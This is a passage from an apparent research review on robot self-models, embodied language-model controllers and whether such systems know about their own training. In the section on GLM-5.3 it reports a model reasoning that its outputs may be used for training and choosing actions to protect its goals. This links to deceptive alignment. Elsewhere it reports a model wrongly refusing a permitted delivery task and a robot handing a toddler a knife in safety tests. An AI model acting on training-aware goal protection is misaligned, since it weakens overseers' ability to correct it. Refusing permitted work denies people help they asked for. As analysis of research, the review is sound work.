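*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes similar designs from Figure and Google DeepMind, in which a language model plans and a vision-language-action model produces the movements. Figure's planner responds quickly because it has 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest language models.

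### A model that outputs movements itself

A vision-language-action model can also control a robot without a separate planner. One example is π*0.6, which folds laundry with an "Advantage: positive" label in its input. Another is MolmoAct, which Berman and colleagues tested on a simulated arm in a kitchen. MolmoAct takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the plate on the stove", and outputs the hand's next movement as seven numbers.

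Developers usually build these models by taking a network already trained on text and pictures and training it further on recorded robot movements, a step called action fine-tuning. Afterward, the network may still contain some of what it learned from text, including facts about machine learning.

| Part | Information about the body | Possible source of facts about machine learning |
|---|---|---|
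| Walking policy of the Go2 | How joint commands move and balance the robot | None in ordinary training |
| Language model steering the Go2 | Descriptions in text, the prompt and camera images | Training text and the prompt |
| MolmoAct | How to move the arm in response to images and instructions | Anything that remains from training on text |

Berman and colleagues also combined the two designs. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and a language model accepted, changed or replaced it. On 40 standard tasks, every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone, partly because the language models overrode good proposals. On three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed by itself, the strongest language models sometimes succeeded.

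Some language models now control a robot without a vision-language-action model. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten scored attempts in new rooms. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, including all ten at playing a toy piano. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry in the washing machine.

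*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026), an index of robot-control systems, ranks general language models in the top two places, ahead of every architecture built specifically for robots. In these systems, the network that decides how the robot moves has also learned about machine learning from text. It can also store information about the robot's body in its notes, so practice can improve its control without changing its weights.

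### Guessing what kind of body it has

In *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could work out what it was connected to. They gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the readings from a wheeled robot with a camera, a laser distance sensor, wheel encoders and an accelerometer. They avoided technical terms in the prompt, for example by calling the laser readings "proximity to obstacles".

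At each step, the model received the latest readings and a summary of its earlier guesses. It then estimated what it was, how large it was, how it moved and what surrounded it. Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored each answer from 0 to 5.

The model first described itself as a "static sensing unit", which scored 0, and later as a mobile indoor robot. Over 657 sets of readings, its average scores were 3.27 for identity, 3.14 for size, 3.37 for movement and 2.59 for surroundings. The study had no human baseline, so it is hard to say whether a score of about 3 is good given only these readings.

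The scoring was lenient because the judge assessed whether a size estimate was plausible for such a robot, not how close it was to the real size. The robot is 54 cm long, 58 cm wide and 23 cm high, but the model's average estimate was 24 cm long, 34 cm wide and 34 cm high. A planner that relied on these estimates could send the robot into a 40 cm gap, where it would get stuck.

Removing one input at a time showed which inputs the answers depended on. Without the camera, the identity score fell to 1.66, and the model often described itself as a hovering inspection drone. Without the summary of earlier guesses, scores jumped between 0 and 5 from one step to the next. Removing any one of the other sensors made little difference.

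Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the system formed a coherent self-model through autonomous exploration. But a separate mapping program drove the robot, so the language model, unlike the 2006 robot's software, could not choose movements to test its guesses. The model also started with what the researchers call "vast pre-trained knowledge of the world". Its success is therefore better evidence that it could recognise a type of machine than that it had measured this particular robot.

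The team also fitted a statistical model to the scores and inferred that recognising its own type helps the system interpret its movement, rather than the reverse. The evidence for this causal order is weak because each guess was based partly on the previous one, so the 657 results are not independent.

### Passing the butter

In Butter-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, a language model controls a small wheeled robot with commands such as driving a set distance, turning, taking a photo and going to a point on a map. The robot has to deliver butter in an office, and five further tasks test parts of that job. Each model tried each task five times. For a human baseline, three people operated the robot through a web page with the same commands, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

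| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini ER 1.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Identify the bag with the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user has taken the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
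| Complete the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 27% | 95% |

Most of these tasks test planning and social understanding, so the averages don't measure body knowledge. Incidents during testing give more direct evidence. One model sent the robot down stairs and began to avoid them only after the team told it that the robot had wheels. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, refused to fetch the butter because it had no arms, although the prompt described the robot's body and the job didn't require arms.

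One sentence in the prompt thus gave the model a fact about its body that the 2006 robot would have had to infer from its movements. But the fact did not always prevent accidents. When the model tried to warn people about some stairs, it drove closer to take a photo and went over the edge. Sharrock and colleagues point out that nobody could list every physical limit of a more complex robot in a prompt.

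These scores are from October 2025, and newer models have better spatial skills. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, which asks models to draw floor plans from photos of apartments, Gemini 4 Carbon matches the human score of 0.586. That test doesn't involve a robot, so it doesn't show whether the model would avoid the stairs.

Berman and colleagues' navigation tests on a simulated Go2 come closer to measuring body knowledge. In one task, the robot has to pass through gaps of different widths, so the model has to account for the robot's size. In another, the program secretly alters the model's commands, and the model has to detect and correct the drift. Claude Mythos Preview had the highest average score across all 11 navigation tasks, 54 out of 100. A compass reading helped every model, which suggests that they had trouble tracking which way the robot was facing.

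A language model may also fail to use what it knows when it controls a body. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as text and then with a simulated robot. In text the models nearly always behaved well. With the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The situations were designed to bring out failures, so this is not the rate to expect in everyday use, and the models often misunderstood what was around them. Still, a model that answers questions about its training correctly in text might not use that knowledge when it controls a robot.

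### A language model that considers its own training

The clearest example of reasoning about training comes from GLM-5.3, a language model with no robot body. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts of standard behavioural tests at the safety organisation Apollo Research. In these transcripts, the model occasionally reasoned that its outputs might be used for training, and that this could make similar behaviour more common in future models. The tasks did not mention training or future models, and the researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning.

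In some cases, GLM-5.3 reasoned that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. It was predicting how a score would change later behaviour, which the reward predictors in robots were not trained to do.

GLM-5.3 partly meets all three conditions for situational awareness: it has some knowledge of how developers train models, it considers which stage it is in, and it applies both to itself. But the transcripts came from tests, so when the model believed it was in training, it was apparently wrong.

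Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. They worry about it because a model with bad goals would need it for deceptive alignment. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Their best guess is that the habit developed during reinforcement learning, from reasoning about how to earn reward and about the test or training setup itself. If so, the model learned facts about training from text, and reinforcement learning encouraged it to use them.

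### Does action fine-tuning erase this knowledge?

GLM-5.3 can reason about its training, but this doesn't show that a language model would keep that ability if engineers turned it into a robot controller. If the language model plans and a separate controller moves the robot, engineers can leave the model's weights unchanged, so its knowledge of training stays intact. Fine-tuning the model to output actions changes its weights, which could either preserve or erase that knowledge.

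Fine-tuning a language model on recorded robot movements may or may not erase what it knows about reinforcement learning. That knowledge probably doesn't help the model predict movements, so nothing in the fine-tuning would keep it from being overwritten. Tharwat and colleagues' robot policy forgot in this way when they fine-tuned it on one task after another. But the movement data don't contradict facts about training, and smaller changes to the weights could leave most of those facts in place.

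Berman and colleagues measured how well MolmoAct completed tasks, and Amin and colleagues measured the speed and success of π*0.6. Neither study tested whether fine-tuning a model on actions preserves or erases what it learned in earlier training.

Butter-Bench compares Gemini ER 1.5, a model fine-tuned to reason about robots, with the general model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts and the general one in 12, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Google has not specified which version of Gemini it fine-tuned, so the two models may also differ in other ways. None of the tasks included questions about training.

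Researchers could test directly whether a model keeps its knowledge of machine learning by asking it the same questions before and after action fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned model could no longer answer in words, they could train probes on its internal state, as Akkaya and colleagues did with the robot hand. To test whether the robot uses any remaining knowledge, they could tell the model that an attempt will or won't be used for training, keep everything else the same, and check whether the robot's movements change.

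### Humanoids that keep learning

Training knowledge would matter most in a robot that goes on changing after its developers put it into use. In their survey of such humanoids, Nguyen and colleagues describe the robot's state as five components:

s = (policy, perception, memory, workflow, body)

A language model can do the work of the workflow component, which divides tasks into steps. The body component covers calibration, the robot's shape and the condition of its sensors and motors. Self-models belong to the body component. They learn from proprioception and are meant to track the robot's shape and dynamics as parts wear out, break or get replaced.

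An update has the form

s_next = E(s, e, θ)

where e is the robot's experience since deployment, E is the procedure that makes the update, and θ is that procedure's settings. Experience can include human feedback, which could leave traces in the robot's memory. But E and θ are not among the five components, so the robot's state does not have to include any description of how updates work.

A language model in the workflow component could still have information about training and oversight procedures, either from text or from a log. Suppose a humanoid's knee motor weakens, and a safety check rejects an update meant to compensate. The self-model could detect the weak motor from the joint readings. The language model could get information about the rejected update only if engineers gave it the log or described the rejection.

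## What the word "self-model" does and does not imply

In robotics, a self-model may be a network that predicts where an arm's tip will be. The same word could also describe a language model's beliefs about how developers train it. Hod Lipson, who helped build the 2006 robot and many later body self-models, places body and mind on a single scale of self-awareness. If he is right, a robot that models its body has taken a first step toward knowing about its training.

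### Lipson's scale

In the 2019 interview with Quanta Magazine, Lipson proposed that a system that can simulate itself "is to some degree self-aware", and that the degree depends on how accurate the simulation is and how far ahead it reaches. He considered "Where is my hand going to move?" and "Why am I here?" to be the same question on different time horizons. When the interviewer asked whether work on modelling the body would converge with work on modelling the mind, Lipson answered that "it's all the same thing".

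Lipson presented this as a hypothesis and said that believing such work will reach human-level cognition takes a leap of faith. In Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022), he described his laboratory's robot arm's self-awareness as trivial compared with that of humans.

This definition's main strength is that engineers can measure what it describes. Lipson's benchmark is the self-model that an engineer writes by hand, and Chen and Tan made this kind of comparison when they tested their learned arm model against a calibrated standard one. Researchers who use the definition can also start with a four-jointed arm instead of a person, and they must turn a vague idea into a working program.

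Lipson prefers to study physical robots partly because they have a boundary that separates the "self" from everything else. But most of what trains a robot lies outside that boundary, so a perfect simulation of everything inside the Go1's shell would leave out its reward function, critic and training algorithm.

### Lengthening the time horizon

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also distinguish self-models by how far ahead they predict. Simple ones predict the immediate result of a motor command, while more complex ones predict the likely outcome of a whole policy or behaviour.

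The stumbling robot shows what a longer horizon requires. Its policy took a long step after 58 percent of stumbles and a short one after the rest, and one round of training raised the share of long steps to 70 percent. Suppose a long step always restores the robot's balance and a short one always leads to a fall. The table gives three models' predictions of the chance of a fall at the next stumble. Each model is as accurate as its data allow.

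| What the model covers | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 0% after a long step, 100% after a short one | The same |
| Body, and the controller as recorded before the update | 42% | 42% |
| Body, controller, scores and learning rule | 42% | 30% |
| True chance of a fall | 42% | 30% |

The body model makes no errors about either step, so higher fidelity would not improve it. It lacks information about which step the controller will choose. The model in the second row has that information but goes out of date when training changes the controller. Each longer prediction needs a kind of record that the previous model never received.

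Lipson could reply that a system might learn weight updates as one more part of its dynamics, and that his laboratory's two-controller robot already modelled something other than a body. Both points support the idea that one method, adjusting a model until its predictions match the data, works for bodies, controllers and perhaps training. But they do not show that making a body model more accurate turns it into a model of training.

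The scale does hold, though, on one reading of "time horizon". A model that had to predict where a robot will be next month, without receiving the robot's future commands, would make fewer errors if it represented the controller, the training schedule and the people who set that schedule. But its data would have to include events such as retraining, and nobody retrained a controller while the 2019 arm was collecting its data.

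"Why am I here?" is also a question about purpose, and a forecast may not contain the answer. A model could predict every movement the Go1 will make next year without representing that Dowdy and Chagas Vaz trained the robot to follow velocity commands.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues' own argument for self-models makes the single scale harder to defend. They suggest that complex organisms benefit from modelling themselves separately from everything else, because they can reuse the self-model for many tasks. But a self-model that leaves out the task cannot predict behaviour that depends on the task, however far ahead its predictions extend.

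### Different kinds of self-knowledge

In 1988, the psychologist Ulric Neisser divided self-knowledge into five kinds and argued that they rest on different forms of information. *The Synthetic Psychology of the Self* (Prescott and Camilleri, 2019) lists signs of each kind that researchers could look for in a robot and adds a sixth kind, the agential self. The last column below gives the closest example from a machine.

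| Kind of self | Some of its signs | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Sensing the body and distinguishing it from the world | The humanoid that picked out its own silhouette |
| Agential | Knowing which events one has caused | A body model that predicts the result of each command |
| Extended | Awareness of a personal past and future, knowing what one will do next | A model of the robot's own controller, for the next action only |
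| Interpersonal | Seeing others as selves, imagining other points of view | The iCub, a humanoid that can work out what a human partner can see |
| Conceptual | Beliefs about who one is, personal goals, a life story | GLM-5.3's reasoning about its own training |
| Private | Having experiences | No agreed test |

A body self-model covers much of the ecological self and some of the agential self. Knowledge of one's training fits best under the conceptual self and the part of the extended self that concerns the future. Knowledge of oversight would usually also involve the interpersonal self, because overseers are often people with reasons for what they do.

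In the iCub robot, engineers built these abilities as separate components. One learns the geometry of the robot's body, partly through self-touch. Another stores memories of faces, voices and actions, and a third uses a learned grammar and a record of past interactions to talk about them. The robot's ability to describe last week's conversation comes from this third component, not from a more accurate model of its arms.

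People, too, can lose the ability to think about their future while keeping other parts of their sense of self. Prescott and Camilleri describe a patient, N.N., who had severe amnesia after a traffic accident. He could still talk about himself and his preferences and describe time in general terms, but when he was asked what he might do tomorrow, his mind went blank. One patient's case isn't enough to decide how to build a machine, but it suggests that thinking about one's future depends on more than an intact sense of oneself in the present.

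Shaun Gallagher's *Philosophical conceptions of the self* (2000) contrasts a minimal self with a narrative self. The minimal self is consciousness of oneself as the subject of immediate experience, and it does not extend over time. The narrative self has a past and a future, and consists of the stories that a person and others tell about that person.

Gallagher further divides the minimal self into a sense of ownership ("my arm is moving") and a sense of agency ("I am moving it"). When a doctor lifts a patient's arm, the patient has a sense of ownership but not of agency. In the model of the brain that Gallagher describes, the sense of agency depends on a prediction, made before any feedback arrives, of what a motor command will do.

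A robot could use its body self-model for a similar purpose. If the two-link arm's software commands the elbow to stay at 90° and the sensor then reads 60°, the mismatch indicates that the command did not produce the movement. A person might have pushed the arm, or a motor might be failing. The robot could therefore tell many of its own movements from imposed ones. This would not show that the robot has a minimal self in Gallagher's sense, which requires consciousness.

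*Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics* (Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska, 2024) reports broad agreement that a minimal self needs no ability to reflect on itself, hold beliefs about itself or be aware that it persists through time. Human infants seem to have a sense of their own bodies and actions by two or three months, long before they can reflect on themselves. A robot could likewise meet the requirements for a minimal self without any information about its training. GLM-5.3, by contrast, can reason about its training but has no body.

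Prescott and colleagues partly agree with Lipson. They expect a full sense of self to emerge from layers of predictive models, with the body at the lower levels and memories, goals and beliefs about oneself higher up. But they treat these as separate subsystems that interact, and cite disorders that damage some while sparing others.

Prescott and colleagues also discuss critics who doubt that present robots have even a minimal self. These critics argue that a living body actively maintains itself against decay, and that adding a program to imitate this is not enough. Prescott and colleagues accept that robots have an impoverished sense of their own bodies. Few have skin, and most have little to sense inside themselves because they do not breathe or digest.

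### A robot that monitors its battery

Robots commonly sense their own battery charge. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at UWE Bristol, uses this as an example in *Robot know thyself* (Robohub, 2012). He suggests that a system is minimally self-aware if it monitors some internal property and reacts appropriately when that property changes. A robot that drives to a charger when its battery runs low qualifies, and so does one that only switches on a warning light.

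A robot that reads its charge level and returns to its charger at a fixed threshold is a borderline case, because reading a charge level is not the same as predicting it. Suppose the robot uses 2 percent of its charge per minute, needs five minutes to reach the charger, and leaves when 10 percent remains. It arrives just as its charge runs out. If a heavy load doubles its consumption, the same rule leaves it stranded halfway. A robot that predicts its own consumption would leave at 20 percent, and that prediction would be a small self-model of its energy use.

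Winfield also ranks robots that simulate the results of their actions above those that only react, because simulation lets them choose the safest action. But he doesn't think self-awareness is a single thing that robots have more or less of, or that any single test could detect every form of it.

His definition leaves open which parts count as the system. Training software often monitors a robot's scores and ends a phase of training when they level off. If that software counts as part of the robot, the robot monitors its own learning and reacts to it, but not if the robot is only the body and its controller.

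### A subnetwork called the "self"

Lipson's laboratory has since looked for a self that nobody designed. *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson, 2026) defines this self as the part of a controller that changes least as a robot learns different behaviours. The paper compares two people thrown into a swimming pool, one with 20 years' experience of moving and one who has never moved. Neither can swim, but the first already knows what kind of body they have.

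In earlier robotics, the word "self" had nearly the opposite meaning. Gallagher describes a robot built by Tani in which a self exists only briefly, while the robot's predictions conflict with its sensor readings.

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues used a simulated robot with four legs and eight motorised joints. Its policy had two layers of 150 neurons each. They used reinforcement learning to train the policy to walk, then to wiggle (turn on the spot), then to bob (hop up and down), and repeated this cycle 50 times. At each switch the policy kept its weights and only the reward function changed. In control runs, they trained policies on walking alone for the same number of phases.

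The search for a self had four steps:

1. Run each policy on the same set of robot states and record the activity of its neurons.
2. Link any two neurons in a layer whose activity has a cosine similarity of at least 0.70, ignoring its sign. Each connected cluster is a subnetwork.
3. Label the largest subnetwork in the layer "self" and all the remaining active neurons "task".
4. Pair each neuron with a similar one in the next policy, and measure how far its activity and its relations to other neurons have changed.

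If a neuron's activity has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner's and its relations have a similarity of 0.8, its persistence is the average of the two, 0.85, and its change is 15 percent.

Over 916 switches in ten runs, the task neurons changed on average by 16.9 percentage points more than the self neurons. The self subnetwork grew to about 80 neurons in the first layer and 30 in the second. With walking alone, the largest subnetwork stayed small and was hardly more stable than the other neurons in the first layer, and only modestly more stable in the second.

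Jhunjhunwala and colleagues calculate a p-value of about 10^−5956, but they caution that it only describes how consistent the gap was, because switches within a run are not independent. The agreement between ten separate runs is better evidence. The team found the same pattern in a six-legged robot and in a robot arm that learned sets of three to five tasks.

Part of the gap may come from how the neurons were paired. Many neurons in a large cluster behave alike, so each is easy to match with a similar neuron in the next policy. A neuron with an unusual pattern has fewer possible matches and may appear to change more. The cluster's shared pattern still has to persist in the next policy, so the pairing is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

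### Freezing and resetting the neurons

Two further experiments tested whether the self subnetwork matters when the robot moves on to another behaviour. In the first, the team froze the incoming weights of either self neurons or the same number of task neurons while the rest of the policy kept learning. In the second, called lesioning, they reset up to 40 neurons per layer to random values of a similar overall size.

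| Test | Matched pairs of runs | Which version did better | Median advantage | Mean advantage | Resampled comparisons that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 594 | Self neurons frozen | 1.6% | 1.9% | 92.7% |
| Lesioning | 504 | Task neurons reset | 0.6% | 2.6% | 91.3% |

Both results are in the predicted direction, but the effects are small, and the direct comparisons fall short of the usual 95 percent standard. A second analysis, which ranked runs within each type of switch, gave more than 99 percent support for both.

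The freezing result adds little to the stability result, because freezing neurons that would hardly have changed has little effect. The lesioning result is more informative, since it suggests that learning the next behaviour relied more on what the self neurons had already learned. The mean advantage is over four times the median, so much of it probably comes from a minority of runs with large differences.

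The lesions also affected the same number of neurons but different proportions of their groups. At the typical sizes, resetting the self subnetwork in the second layer would have affected all of its roughly 30 neurons, while the matching lesion would have affected well under half of the roughly 80 task neurons. Losing a whole group may do more harm than losing part of one, whatever the group contains.

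### Does stability show a model of the body?

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues interpret the stable subnetwork as a reusable representation of the robot's body. The body stayed the same through every switch, but so did gravity, friction, the flat ground, the layout of the sensor readings and the settings of the learning algorithm. The team used the simulator's default settings to make sure that the result did not depend on fine-tuning, but the physics still did not vary between switches. A network could reuse what it has learned about a flat floor just as well as what it has learned about its legs.

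Parts of the reward stayed constant too. In simplified form, the rewards for wiggling and bobbing were

wiggle = α × turning − λ_v × drift − λ_jerk × jerk + other terms

bob = β × rising − λ_drift × drift − λ_jerk × jerk

where drift is sideways movement and jerk is the squared change in the motor commands. The reward for walking also penalised large or rapidly changing torques. All three rewards therefore discouraged abrupt motor commands, and a stable group of neurons might be what keeps the commands smooth. In that case, the "self" would partly reflect what the designers rewarded.

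An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one constant at a time between phases. The table shows which change should disrupt the subnetwork most under each explanation.

| Change between phases | If it models the body | If it reflects the surroundings | If it reflects shared rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter legs | Large change | Small change | Small change |
| A more slippery floor | Small change | Large change | Small change |
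| No penalty for jerk | Small change | Small change | Large change |

The results would probably be less clear-cut, because a robot with shorter legs also has to push against the floor differently. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues propose tests with damaged joints and changed friction, but they want to find out whether reusing the subnetwork helps the robot cope.

The size of the robot arm's self subnetwork varied with the set of tasks, although the arm was the same. This is a hint that the body is not the whole explanation, since a pure description of the arm would be less likely to vary in this way. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues suggest that the amount of stable structure may depend on the number and kind of tasks.

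The researchers acknowledge several other limits. The study covered only three behaviours, and neurons that are active together do not necessarily share a function. The subnetwork was clearest in medium-sized networks, because very large ones have less need to reuse structure and very small ones never learn the behaviours properly. The team also built a physical robot, but it only replayed joint angles recorded in simulation, so the network never controlled a real body.

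Even if later tests confirm that the subnetwork contains body information, it might not be a self-model in the sense of a predictive model. Its neurons help turn sensor readings into motor commands, but nobody has shown that they predict the body's shape or motion.

### A rule for using the word

A self-model need not concern a body at all. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify images or film reviews and, at the same time, to predict the activity of some of their own neurons. The loss was

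L = w_c L_c + (w_s / n) Σ(â − a)²

where L_c is the classification error, a is the true activity of a neuron, â is the predicted activity, n is the number of neurons, and the two weights w set the importance of each task.

A network can reduce the second term by making better predictions or by making its activity easier to predict. The two-link arm's model can only make better predictions, because adjusting the model does not change the length of the real forearm. Premakumar and colleagues found that the networks became simpler by two measures when they predicted their own activity, usually with little effect on accuracy. The smallest networks failed at their main task when they had to give the most weight to self-prediction.

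The researchers removed the self-predicting outputs before measuring how simple the networks were, so the gain in simplicity remained after the self-model was gone. A robot arm that plans with its self-model, by contrast, has to keep it.

These differences suggest that anyone who says a system has a self-model should also say what the model represents, which data it learned from and what the system uses it for.

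| System | What it models | Data | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm filmed by five depth cameras | The space the arm fills | Joint angles and depth images | Planning movements and diagnosing damage |
| Two-controller robot | The commands of one controller | Recorded light readings and commands | Choosing filters for that controller |
| Networks of Premakumar and colleagues | The activity of their own neurons | That activity during training | Simplifying the network during training |
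| "Self" subnetwork of Jhunjhunwala and colleagues | Not yet established | Simulated practice at several behaviours, with rewards | Helping to produce motor commands |

A reader can most quickly check a claim that a robot knows about its training by looking at the data column, because only records of the training or text about it could support such a claim.
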